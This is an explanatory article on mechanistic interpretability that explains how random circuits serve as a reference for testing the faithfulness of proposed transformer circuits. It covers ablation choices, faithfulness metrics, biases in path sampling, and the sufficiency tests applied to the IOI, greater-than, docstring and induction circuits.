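# Random circuits as a reference for judging circuit faithfulness in transformers

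## Circuits, faithfulness and why a score needs a comparison

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain, part by part, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, they often look for circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers propose is responsible for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To test the proposal, they switch off everything outside the circuit and measure how closely what remains reproduces the behaviour of the whole model, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret on its own, because an arbitrary part of the same network might score nearly as well. Some researchers therefore also score randomly drawn circuits and count how many score lower than the proposed one.

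### The model as a graph

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A transformer is a stack of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process each token position separately. The components pass information to each other through the residual stream, a running sum at each position. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes each component as reading from the stream and adding its output back.

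Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component is the total of what the earlier components have added. One can therefore draw the model as a computation graph. Its nodes are the input, the heads, the MLP layers and the output, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that receives its signal. GPT-2 small, the model in many of the best-known circuit studies, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives its edge count as 32,491, which follows from this layout. Each head takes three separate inputs: a query and a key, which determine where it attends, and a value, which determines what it copies. Each layer therefore has 36 head inputs, and each of these has one edge from the model's input and one from each of the 13 components in every earlier layer. Over 12 layers, that makes 31,320 edges. The MLP layers receive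 another 1,014 and the output 157.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define a circuit as a subgraph that contains the input and output nodes and a set of edges connecting them. The complement is all the edges the circuit leaves out. Published circuits are small compared with the full model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, count 963 edges in one well-known GPT-2 small circuit and 235 in another, which would be about 3% and 0.7% of the model's edges if both papers count edges alike.

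### Running a circuit on its own

To run a circuit on its own, one has to substitute something for the signals its components receive from the rest of the model. This substitution is called ablation.

Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", a model should continue with two digits above 73 to keep the years in order. Shi and colleagues use this prompt as an illustration. The dataset behind the task, from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), has only years beginning with 11 to 17, because GPT-2 tends to treat more recent years as single tokens. Researchers commonly send one of three things along the removed edges.

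Zero ablation, the simplest and crudest option, replaces the original signal with zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on the average signal as a constant offset. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces the signal on each removed edge with its average over a collection of prompts. This removes information that varies between the prompts and keeps information they share. With an average over many war sentences, the removed edges would no longer carry "73", but they would still carry the fact that a two-digit year comes next. The choice of prompts therefore affects what is removed. Wang and colleagues studied a task with a repeated name and averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences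 would have preserved the fact that a name occurs twice.

Resampling sends signals recorded on one other prompt. In symmetric token replacement (STR), that prompt is the original with its key words swapped, here "The war lasted from the year 1901 to the year 19". The experimenter first runs the whole model on the 1901 prompt and stores every component's output. They then run it on the 1973 prompt, using the stored signals for edges outside the circuit and live signals for edges inside it, so only the circuit's edges can carry the information that the war began in 73 rather than 01.

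Hanna and colleagues tested their greater-than circuit in this way. The circuit consists of a few attention heads that attend to the start year and four late MLP layers that raise the probability of later years. Their task score is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The full model averaged 0.817 and the circuit 0.727. When they reversed the experiment, giving the circuit the "01" signals and the rest of the model the original prompt, the score fell to −0.366, so the model now gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

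Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. Under zero ablation, a greater-than circuit would need to include the components that recognise that a year comes next, whereas under mean ablation or STR the replacement activations already supply that information. Experimenters also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Replacing a node's output changes what every later component receives, while replacing the signal on an edge changes the input to only one of them.

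### Two forms of the faithfulness score

Most faithfulness scores take one of two forms, and they run in opposite directions.

The first form is a distance between circuit and model. Write s(M) for the model's task score on a prompt and s(C) for the circuit's. Shi and colleagues take

|s(M) − s(C)|ᵏ, with k equal to 1 or 2,

and average it over the prompts. Lower is more faithful, and 0 is a perfect match. Suppose the model scores 0.8 on each of two greater-than prompts, and the circuit scores 0.9 on one and 0.7 on the other. The absolute difference is 0.1 both times, so the distance is 0.1, or 0.01 in the squared version. The order of operations matters here. Averaging the scores first gives 0.8 for both model and circuit, and the difference vanishes. Miller and colleagues found this to be a practical concern: a well-known circuit that matched GPT-2 small fairly well on average was far off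 on many single prompts.

Another distance is the KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. It is the average, over all possible outputs, of the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the circuit's, with each output weighted by the model's probability. If the model puts 0.8 on valid years and 0.2 on invalid ones, and the circuit puts 0.7 and 0.3, the KL divergence over these two outcomes is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.026. Identical distributions give 0. Some researchers, such as Geng and colleagues, report the negative of the KL divergence, so that higher values mean a more faithful circuit.

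The second form is a normalised score,

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average task score and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every edge ablated. A value of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that the circuit does no better than nothing. Take the greater-than averages of 0.817 for the model and 0.727 for the circuit, and suppose that the empty circuit scores −0.40. (A negative value is plausible under STR, since the output is then just the model's answer to the "01" prompt, and many of the years it favours come before the real start year.) The normalised score is 1.127/1.217, or about 0.93. Had the empty circuit scored 0, the same circuit would get 0.89.

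Scores can also exceed 1, which means that the circuit does the task better than the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes two measures that the MIB benchmark uses to summarise faithfulness over circuits of several sizes. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better, so scores above 1 count as good. The second is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best, so scores above 1 count as bad. Only the second measures how close the circuit is to the model.

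### The circuits that researchers test

A handful of circuits serve as standard test cases.

- The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, picks an end year later than the start year; Shi and colleagues test a simplified version of the one that Hanna and colleagues found.
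- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, in a four-layer transformer without MLP layers.
- The induction circuit, in a two-layer transformer of the same kind, continues a repeated sequence, so that "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" leads to "ley".
- The Tracr circuits belong to tiny transformers that nobody trained: a compiler called Tracr writes a short program directly into the weights, one program to reverse a sequence and another to compute what proportion of the tokens are the letter x.

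Tracr circuits are the nearest thing to a right answer because the program is known. But Miller and colleagues showed that even this answer depends on the ablation method. In the model that counts x's, one edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but can be left out under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy.

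### The score of the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit shows why a faithfulness score is hard to interpret on its own. Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small by subtracting the logit of the wrong name ("John") from that of the right one ("Mary"). The full model averaged 3.56. They defined faithfulness as the absolute gap between the model's average and the circuit's. In the main text of their paper, this gap is 0.46, or 13% of the model's average. Shi and colleagues quote the circuit's faithfulness as 0.2 and object that the significance of such a score is unclear without a reference point, an objection that applies to either number.

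A circuit that carried no information about the names should have an average logit difference near 0, and hence a gap of about 3.56. The gap of 0.46 is far smaller, but doing better than an uninformative circuit is a very weak test. Wang and colleagues also scored a naive circuit, a cut-down version of their own without several groups of heads, and its gap was only 0.1. By this measure the naive circuit was more faithful, although they could show more easily that it was incomplete.

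We also can't apply one passing mark, such as 90% of the model's score, everywhere, because a mark that is hard to reach under one method may be easy to reach under another. Miller and colleagues remeasured the IOI circuit, which recovers 87% of the model's logit difference by the original method. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the figure substantially. Replacing mean ablation with resampling lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. Across combinations of these choices, the figure ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

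Comparing the circuit with others partly solves this problem, provided that all of them undergo the same ablation on the same prompts. A gap of 0.46 would be remarkable if most circuits of the same size had a gap near 3.5, but not if a third of them had a gap under 0.4. In an early comparison of this kind, Hanna and colleagues compared their circuit with others of similar size and location. Circuits that broke every path from the input through the important heads and MLP layers to the output performed very badly. Among circuits that kept at least one such path, performance rose with each additional component shared with the original circuit.

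### Testing against chance

To make such a comparison a statistical test, researchers start with a null hypothesis, the explanation they try to rule out. Here, the null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit does not stand out among random circuits. What counts as a random circuit depends on the sampling procedure, which usually combines random paths from input to output. The reference distribution, or null distribution, consists of the scores of all the circuits the procedure could produce, each weighted by its probability of being drawn. There are far too many of these circuits to score, so researchers draw a finite reference set.

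A candidate circuit's quantile is the fraction of random circuits that are less faithful than it is. A candidate that is more faithful than 90% of random circuits is at the 0.9 quantile.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the candidate as the one observed, if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the candidate beats at most half of all random circuits, and in the experiment it beats seven of eight drawn at random. Under the null hypothesis, the candidate has at most a one-half chance of winning each comparison, so the probability of seven or more wins is at most that of seven or more heads in eight fair coin tosses, which is 9/256, or about 0.035. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so this candidate would pass. The sufficiency test of Shi and colleagues works on the same principle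 but replaces half with a larger share.

A p-value of 0.035 is calculated by assuming that the candidate is ordinary, so it is not the probability that the candidate is ordinary. A test that only counts wins also gives the same p-value for seven narrow wins as for seven overwhelming ones.

### Matching the model, beating chance and finding the mechanism

Comparing a circuit with random circuits tests only whether its faithfulness could be due to chance. It doesn't test whether the circuit performs as well as the full model or whether it is the mechanism the model actually uses, though these three questions are easy to confuse.

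Shi and colleagues tested whether circuits perform as well as the full model by checking which got the higher task score on each prompt. If the two were equally good, each should score higher about half the time. The circuit scored higher on 24% of inputs for IOI, 10% for docstring, 7% for greater-than and 3% for induction, so all four circuits fell short of the model. This test doesn't show how they compare with random circuits. A circuit can be clearly worse than the full model and still be better than nearly every random circuit of its size. And if random circuits are so large that most of them come very close to the model, a circuit that does the same isn't special.

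It is harder to judge whether a circuit captures the model's mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical parallel circuits, either of which is enough for the task. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that names only one leaves out half of the mechanism. Something similar happens in trained models. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a discovery algorithm repeatedly on a copying task in five language models and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits' edges differed depending on how common the tokens in the prompts were, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed anything different. Faithfulness scores can also rank circuits wrongly. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally sized circuits from four discovery algorithms. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the algorithm, the circuit with the better KL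 score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts.

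## Building a random circuit from sampled paths

Shi and colleagues build each random circuit from complete paths through the model. A path is a chain of edges from the computation graph's input, the embeddings, to its output, the logits. They set a minimum circuit size of k edges and proceed as follows.

1. Start with an empty circuit.
2. Take a random walk from the embeddings to the logits: follow an edge to a later component, then one of that component's outgoing edges, and so on until the walk reaches the output.
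3. Add the walk's edges to the circuit, ignoring any that are already there.
4. Stop if the circuit has at least k edges. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

A toy graph has an input I, two heads A and B in the first layer, two heads C and D in the second, and an output O. As in a transformer, every node has an edge to every node in the later layers. The graph therefore has 13 edges, with five from I, three each from A and B, and one each from C and D.

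Suppose k is 6 and the first walk is I-C-O, which adds two edges. The second walk, I-A-C-O, has three edges, but C-O is already in the circuit, so the total rises only to four. The third walk is I-C-O again and adds nothing. The fourth walk, I-B-D-O, adds three edges, and the procedure stops with seven edges instead of six.

The overshoot is usually harmless in a large model. The longest path in GPT-2 small passes through one head and the MLP in each of the 12 layers and has 25 edges, so a circuit can exceed k by at most 24. That is a small error for a circuit of several hundred edges, but overshoot could matter in a tiny transformer. In deeper graphs, overlap can also create paths that were not sampled. If two sampled paths cross at a head, the circuit also contains the two paths that join the beginning of one to the end of the other.

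The value of k also depends on what counts as an edge. The final version of the paper counts only edges adjacent to nodes in the residual stream, according to the README of its accompanying software, blei-lab's *Circuitry*. Partly because of this change, some results differ from those in an earlier workshop version.

### Why whole paths

An edge can affect the output in response to the prompt only if it lies on a complete path inside the circuit. Drawing k edges at random from the list of all edges would be simpler than sampling paths, but edges drawn that way often don't lie on a complete path.

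The toy graph has 286 possible sets of three edges. Only 110 of them contain a complete path from I to O, and only eight have all three edges on such paths. The average set has about 0.6 edges on a complete path.

A larger graph offers more ways to connect, but most edges sampled individually for a small circuit still lie on no complete path from input to output. Suppose each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges has a 3% chance of being included, which gives about 963 edges, the size of the larger circuit that Geng and colleagues counted. One can estimate layer by layer how many components are connected to the input, and then, working backwards, how many of those also lead to the output. Both estimates err on the high side, and together they put at most about 15% of the edges, or roughly 145, on a complete path.

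Many of the losses occur late in the model. Heads in the last layer receive 16% of the model's edges, but each has only two outgoing edges, one to the MLP in its layer and one to the output, so about 97% of these heads lead nowhere.

Under STR, edges that aren't on a complete path have no effect. If no live signal reaches an edge's source, the source recomputes the value stored from the other prompt. If the edge's destination doesn't lead to the output, the edge can't affect the output. Under zero ablation, a component without live inputs may still produce a constant, so an edge from it can shift the output, but that edge carries no information about the prompt.

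A candidate with no dead edges would therefore have a large advantage over sets of individually sampled edges of the same nominal size. Building the random circuits from whole paths removes this advantage, but it can also favor the random circuits. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) point out in *IPE* that earlier discovery methods keep the highest-scoring edges, often without requiring them to form coherent paths. A candidate found this way may contain dead edges, while a random circuit built from paths has none.

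### A random walk does not sample paths evenly

The toy graph has nine paths from I to O. If a random walk chooses each outgoing edge with equal probability at every step, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The walk goes straight from I to O with probability 1/5. To take I-A-C-O, it goes to A with probability 1/5 and then to C with probability 1/3. The only edge out of C leads to O, so the path has probability 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/15.

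| Path | Random walk | Even sampling |
|---|---|---|
| I-O | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| I-C-O, I-D-O | 1/5 each | 1/9 each |
| I-A-O, I-B-O | 1/15 each | 1/9 each |
| I-A-C-O, I-A-D-O, I-B-C-O, I-B-D-O | 1/15 each | 1/9 each |

Three of the nine paths account for 60% of the walks, and all three skip the first layer. Three of the nine paths (33%) go through head A, but only 20% of walks do. Random walks on such graphs generally don't sample every path with equal probability, and the documentation for *Path enumeration sampling*, a routine in a network analysis package, includes a warning about this.

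To sample paths evenly, one counts the paths from each node to O, working backward from O. O counts as 1. C and D each have one path to O. A has three, one directly to O, one through C and one through D. B also has three. I has 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9. The walk then goes to each successor with a probability proportional to its count. From I, it goes to A with probability 3/9 and to O with probability 1/9. From A, it goes to C, D or O with probability 1/3 each. The path I-A-C-O has probability 3/9 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/9, the same as every other path.

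*Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information* is a game theory paper, but its appendix contains this algorithm and a short proof. 

The proof in the paper (2025) multiplies the step probabilities along a path. Each probability is the path count at the next node divided by the path count at the current one, so the product simplifies to 1 divided by the total number of paths. Counting the paths takes one pass over the graph, so it is fast even when there are too many to list.

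One could instead keep the ordinary walk and weight each path by one over its probability. In the toy graph, I-O would get a weight of 5 and I-A-C-O a weight of 15, and over many walks the weights would average 9, the number of paths. Rote (2026) proves in *Estimating the Number of Nodes and Paths in a DAG* that such estimates are correct on average, but they can be extremely noisy. In one of his examples, a graph with 40,320 nodes, a single walk's estimate of the node count had a standard deviation of about 1.6 million. Weights are also awkward for random circuits because each circuit combines many paths and stops growing at a set size.

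### The bias in GPT-2 small

Shi and colleagues don't specify how their walk chooses its next edge, and the blei-lab README doesn't either. The figures below are based on the assumption that all outgoing edges are equally likely. At first, each head also counts as a single destination, which reduces the graph from 32,491 edges to 11,611.

In each layer, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, which makes 13 options, and it can go through the MLP or skip it, which makes two. That gives 26 combinations per layer and 26¹², or about 95 million billion, paths through the 12 layers. If paths are sampled evenly, a path uses a head in a given layer with probability 12/13 and the MLP with probability 1/2. On average, it visits 12 × 12/13 + 12 × 1/2 = 17.1 components and has about 18 edges, including the one to the output.

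A random walk visits the first layer's MLP with probability 1/145, or about 0.7%, compared with 50% for an evenly sampled path. This MLP, the 143 components in the other 11 layers, and the output make up the last 145 nodes. From any earlier node, the walk's next step is equally likely to go to any later node, so the first of these 145 nodes it reaches is equally likely to be any of them. Because the walk only moves forward, it visits the MLP only if it reaches the MLP before the other 144.

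The same argument works for every layer. The probability of visiting one of the heads is 12/157 in the first layer, 12/144 in the second, and so on up to 12/14 in the last. These probabilities add up to 2.76. The MLP probabilities run from 1/145 to 1/2 and add up to 0.72. Since every walk also ends at the output, the average number of edges is 2.76 + 0.72 + 1, or about 4.5.

The bias toward late layers comes from the direction of the walk. A walk from the logits back to the embeddings, with all incoming edges equally likely, would visit a first-layer head 92% of the time and a last-layer head 8%.

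### Separate query, key and value inputs

The full count of 32,491 edges includes a head's query, key and value inputs separately, following Shi and colleagues. If the walk also treats these inputs as separate outgoing edges, it is three times as likely to move to a given head as to a given MLP or the output.

| | Random walk, one edge per head | Random walk, three edges per head | Even sampling, one edge per head | Even sampling, three edges per head |
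|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average edges per path | 4.5 | 4.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 |
| Visits a first-layer head | 7.6% | 8.1% | 92% | 97% |
| Visits the first MLP | 0.7% | 0.2% | 50% | 50% |
| Visits a last-layer head | 86% | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| Visits the last MLP | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Splitting the inputs barely changes the length of the paths, but it cuts a random walk's chance of visiting the first MLP by almost two thirds.

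It also means that a complete path doesn't always carry a signal. A query or key affects only where a head attends. Under zero ablation, a head that receives a live query but no live value has the same value at every position, so its output is the same wherever it attends. The path then does nothing unless another path supplies the head with a live value. This problem is smaller under STR because the stored values differ between positions, so a change in attention can still change the output.

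### Three ways to generate random circuits

Sampling paths uniformly favors edges between nearby layers, because a path that uses an edge across several layers has to skip everything in between, and very few of the 26¹² paths do. The table shows how often a single path in GPT-2 small uses particular edges, again with one edge per head.

| Edge | Random walk | Even sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A first-layer head to a second-layer head | 1 in 22,765 | 1 in 338 |
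| A fourth-layer head to an eighth-layer head | 1 in 12,508 | 1 in 5.9 million |
| The 11th MLP to the 12th | 1 in 210 | 1 in 52 |
| The input to a last-layer head | 1 in 157 | 1 in 48 million billion |

Random walks produce shallow circuits, with many direct edges from the input and most of their components in the last few layers. Evenly sampled paths produce deep circuits made almost entirely of edges between neighbouring layers. Uniform edge sets, which some later studies use, include every edge with the same probability, but most edges in small sets are dead.

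These differences affect how hard the test is for a given candidate circuit. The IOI circuit has groups of heads several layers apart, so it depends on edges that evenly sampled paths hardly ever include. Random walks include these edges more often, so they should be harder for this circuit to beat. The greater-than circuit has four MLPs in the last four layers. An evenly sampled path is several times more likely than a random walk to connect two neighbouring MLPs there, so even sampling may well be the harder test for this part of the circuit.

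Brunello and colleagues base their search for important paths on the observation that longer paths tend to have less influence on the model's prediction. If so, a small circuit made of a few 18-edge paths should reproduce less of the model's behaviour than one of the same size made of many short paths. We can't tell how large this effect is from the counts alone, so measuring it would require scoring all three kinds of random circuit on the same task.

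When a uniform edge set contains 90% of the model's edges, nearly all of them lie on complete paths, so dead edges are no longer a problem. Random walks can also produce circuits this large. With one edge per head, about 32,000 walks are enough. Sampling paths evenly is impractical at this size because it would take more than a trillion paths to collect enough of the long edges.

Random walks and uniform edge sets leave out different edges, even when both contain 90% of the model's edges. After 32,000 walks, a random-walk circuit is still missing about a quarter of the edges out of the first-layer heads, but almost none of those out of the last six layers. It will therefore usually contain all of a late-layer candidate, and Shi and colleagues expect a random circuit that contains the candidate to be about as faithful as the candidate itself. A uniform edge set is missing a tenth of the edges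 throughout the model, so its chance of containing every edge of a 235-edge candidate is about 0.9²³⁵, or roughly 2 in 100 billion. A late-layer candidate could therefore be hard to distinguish by faithfulness from random-walk circuits, but much easier to distinguish from uniform edge sets.

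## The sufficiency test on four published circuits

A candidate circuit passes the sufficiency test of Shi and colleagues if it is more faithful than at least a chosen share of random circuits. They applied the test to the IOI, greater-than, docstring and induction circuits, and varied the size of the random circuits to see how large they could be before the candidate failed the test.

### Counting wins

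Write F(C) for the distance between a circuit C and the model, so that a lower value means a more faithful circuit. The candidate C\* beats a random circuit Cʳ if F(C\*) < F(Cʳ). The null hypothesis is

P(F(C\*) < F(Cʳ)) ≤ q\*,

where the probability is over the random draw of Cʳ and q\* is the target quantile. In words, the candidate beats at most a share q\* of the circuits that the sampling procedure produces. Shi and colleagues set q\* to 0.9 and the significance level to 0.05. For F, they use the squared version of their distance. The test then has four steps.

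1. Score the candidate.
2. Draw n random circuits of the chosen size (here, n is 100) and score each of them.
3. Count the candidate's wins, W.
4. Calculate the probability of at least W wins in n comparisons if the candidate won each one with probability q\*.

The last step is a one-sided binomial test, and its p-value is

p = Σ C(n, w) (q\*)ʷ (1 − q\*)ⁿ⁻ʷ, summed from w = W to n,

where C(n, w) is the number of ways to choose w comparisons out of n. It works like the coin-toss example with seven wins out of eight, except that the coin now lands heads 90% of the time.

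A candidate needs to win at least 96 of the 100 comparisons to pass. Winning 90 isn't enough, because a candidate that beats exactly 90% of random circuits would do that well more often than not. The p-value is 0.058 with 95 wins, 0.024 with 96, and 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, with all 100.

The inequality is strict, so a tie counts against the candidate. The p-value accounts only for the randomness in drawing the random circuits, not for the error in scores computed from a limited set of prompts. The induction dataset, for example, has 40 sequences of 300 tokens. A candidate that beats the random circuits on those 40 sequences might do worse on another 40, and drawing more random circuits wouldn't reveal this.

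### Random circuits with 30% and 90% of the edges

The four candidate circuits and the models they come from differ greatly in size. The table gives each circuit's edge count from the paper. Each model's total edge count follows from its layout, with separate query, key and value inputs for each head. The two small models have eight heads per layer and no MLPs.

| Circuit | Edges in the circuit | Edges in the model | Share of the model | Ablation |
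|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 963 | 32,491 | 3.0% | STR |
| Greater-than | 235 | 32,491 | 0.7% | STR |
| Docstring | 24 | 1,281 | 1.9% | STR |
| Induction | 6 | 257 | 2.3% | Zero |

Shi and colleagues found that the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size has about 29,200 edges, 30 times as many as the IOI circuit and 124 times as many as the greater-than circuit. The docstring and induction circuits outperformed random circuits containing 30% of their models' edges, which is about 384 edges for docstring (16 times as many as the docstring circuit) and 77 for induction (13 times as many as the induction circuit).

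The researchers use the size of the random circuits to adjust the difficulty of the test. A random circuit with no edges transmits nothing about the prompt and should be easy to beat. A random circuit with every edge is the model itself, so its distance is 0 and no candidate can beat it. Between these extremes, difficulty should generally rise with size, though not necessarily at every step, because adding an edge can make a circuit less faithful.

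Shi and colleagues call the test easier but important when the random circuits are the same size as the candidate. Passing this version shows that the candidate is unlike a typical random circuit with the same number of edges. Passing against much larger random circuits is more impressive, since they contain far more of the model.

The IOI circuit's 90% and the docstring circuit's 30% don't show that the IOI circuit is better. The percentages refer to different models, and a large random circuit is much more likely to include all of a 24-edge candidate than all of a 963-edge one.

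### Better than chance, worse than the model

All four circuits fell short of the full model in the prompt-by-prompt comparison, which Shi and colleagues call the equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the probability of the circuit scoring higher than the full model on a prompt is between 0.4 and 0.6.

The sufficiency and equivalence tests can disagree because the first measures how far a circuit's scores are from the model's, while the second measures how often the circuit outscores the model. Suppose the model scores 0.80 on every greater-than prompt and a circuit scores 0.79. The squared distance is only 0.0001, so the circuit could easily beat nearly every random circuit, but it fails the equivalence test because it never outscores the model. Another circuit might score 1.0 on half the prompts and 0.6 on the rest. It passes the equivalence test because it outscores the model half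 the time, even though its squared distance is 400 times as large.

The failures, then, don't measure how far each circuit was from the model. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives more direct evidence for three of the four circuits. It measures the KL divergence between model and circuit under resampling and looks for the inputs on which they differ most. The IOI and docstring circuits failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks. A circuit can fail in this way and still beat 90% of random circuits, because the random circuits may fail more often or more badly.

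The tests also differ in their default result. A circuit passes the equivalence test unless the data show that it differs from the model, so a small dataset makes passing easier. It passes the sufficiency test only if the data show that it beats enough random circuits.

### When a random circuit contains the candidate

A random circuit that includes every edge of the candidate, called a superset, should be about as faithful as the candidate. If a superset scores higher, that is little evidence against the candidate, and it might even be a sign that the candidate contains the right edges.

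Shi and colleagues address this by limiting the target quantile. If a share η of the random circuits are supersets, they cap q\* at 1 − η. For instance, if 30% are supersets, a candidate shouldn't have to beat more than 70% of the random circuits.

In practice, q\* has to be somewhat lower than this limit. Suppose a candidate beats every random circuit except the supersets, all of which match or beat it. Its true share of wins is then 1 − η. If q\* is also 1 − η, the null hypothesis is true, and the candidate passes at most 5% of the time despite being as good as the test allows.

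Supersets also lead to a prediction about how often the candidate should win. According to the circuit hypothesis, a small subnetwork carries out the task. If the candidate is that subnetwork, a random circuit should be as faithful as the candidate only if it contains the candidate:

P(Cʳ is at least as faithful as C\*) = P(Cʳ contains C\*).

The candidate's share of wins should therefore be 1 minus the probability of containment. Shi and colleagues estimated both quantities for random circuits of different sizes. As the probability of containment rose, the share of wins fell roughly as predicted.

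The equation depends on three assumptions: the candidate has no unnecessary edges, no other part of the model can do the same job, and extra edges do no harm. If either of the first two is false, random circuits will match the candidate more often than they contain it. If the third is false, random circuits that contain the candidate may do worse than it. There is reason to doubt the third assumption, because the IOI circuit contains the naive circuit of Wang and colleagues, yet the naive circuit was closer to the model on average.

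### The 90% result for IOI

The simplest way to estimate how often supersets occur is to assume that a random circuit includes each of the model's edges independently with probability s. It then contains all m edges of the candidate with probability sᵐ. At 90% size, this is 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08, for the docstring circuit and 0.9⁹⁶³, or about 10⁻⁴⁴, for the IOI circuit.

| Circuit | Edges | Chance that a 90% random circuit contains it | Size at which 10% of random circuits contain it |
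|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 6 | 0.53 | 68% |
| Docstring | 24 | 0.08 | 91% |
| Greater-than | 235 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 99.0% |
| IOI | 963 | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 99.8% |

The last column shows the size at which a target of 0.9 reaches the limit of 1 − η. Even slightly below that size, a very good candidate can easily fail. A docstring circuit that lost only to supersets would win 92% of comparisons on average against random circuits of 90% size, but it would have only about a 9% chance of getting the required 96 wins out of 100.

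If edges are included independently, random circuits with 90% of the model's edges contain the whole IOI circuit too rarely to matter. They would typically miss about 96 of its 963 edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness, but the chance that a random circuit includes all of the remaining 770 is still only about 10⁻³⁵.

The random circuits in the 90% result are less like the full model than their size suggests, because a tenth of the edges carry signals from a prompt with other names. Many of those edges may belong to the mechanism that identifies the right name. The IOI circuit can therefore win because it is very faithful, or because this damage makes the random circuits very unfaithful. Separating the two explanations requires the distances themselves as well as the number of wins.

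The result rules out the worry that any sufficiently large part of GPT-2 small would perform the task as faithfully as the IOI circuit. It doesn't show that the 963 edges are the right ones, because a slightly different circuit, such as the naive one, might also beat the same random circuits.

### How path sampling changes the probabilities

The random circuits in the actual test consist of whole paths, so their edges aren't included independently. In the simplified random-walk example for GPT-2 small, a random circuit with 90% of the edges is missing about a quarter of the edges that leave first-layer heads. An edge that leaves a head in the last four layers has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being missing. The probability that a random circuit contains a candidate circuit therefore depends heavily on where the candidate's edges are.

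- If all 963 edges came out of heads in the last four layers, more than 99.9% of the random circuits would contain the candidate.
- If ten of the edges came out of first-layer heads and the rest were certain to be present, about 6% would contain it.
- With 50 edges out of first-layer heads, fewer than one in a million would.

A figure of 10⁻⁴⁴ for independent edges can thus become almost anything under path sampling. The IOI circuit has heads in the first layer, which help detect the repeated name, so it is not one of the late-layer circuits that random walks nearly always contain. The test result also implies that the IOI circuit is more faithful than over 90% of random circuits, leaving aside the small chance of a false positive. Fewer than a tenth of the random circuits can therefore be supersets at least as faithful as the IOI circuit, so either supersets are fairly rare or many of them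 are less faithful than it.

Path sampling also affects how the random circuits fail, since most of their missing edges are in the early layers. If the IOI circuit outperforms path-sampled circuits, that may be partly because the task depends on early edges.

### Why induction looks closer to the ideal than docstring

As the random circuits grew, the induction and docstring circuits had similar win curves but different containment curves. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the induction circuit is closer to the ideal.

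The edge counts help explain why, since a random circuit is far more likely to include all six edges of the induction circuit than all 24 of the docstring circuit. At 60% size, treating edges as independent, the probabilities are about 5% and 0.0005%. If both candidates start losing at similar sizes, supersets can account for more of the induction circuit's losses. More of the docstring circuit's losses must then be to random circuits that lack some of its edges but are at least as faithful.

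Those random circuits may contain the part of the docstring circuit that matters. Shi and colleagues removed a few of the docstring circuit's edges without affecting its faithfulness, which supports this explanation. The random circuits may also contain another route to the same answer. Either would mean that the 24 edges aren't the exact set the model needs.

The two circuits are hard to compare, however, because the induction circuit was tested in a two-layer model under zero ablation and the docstring circuit in a four-layer model under STR. Zero ablation also removes constant signals, so a random circuit missing a few edges may do much worse under it. This could reduce the number of accidental matches for the induction circuit even if it were no closer to the ideal. Testing both circuits under the same ablation would help separate the effect of the ablation from a real difference between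 the circuits.

The induction circuit also did worst in the equivalence comparison. Random circuits seldom match it unless they contain it, so it is closest to the ideal in that respect, but it still performs the task less well than the model on nearly every input.

### What counts as an edge

The meaning of "30% of the model" depends on the counting rule. The blei-lab README mentions that the rule changed between the workshop and final versions of the paper, but it doesn't give the old rule in full or list the results that changed.

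The old rule may also have counted connections inside the heads. The software represents a head's query, key and value inputs as separate nodes, so connecting each of them to the head could count as three extra edges per head. This would add 432 edges to GPT-2 small, for a total of 32,923, and 96 to the docstring model, for a total of 1,377.

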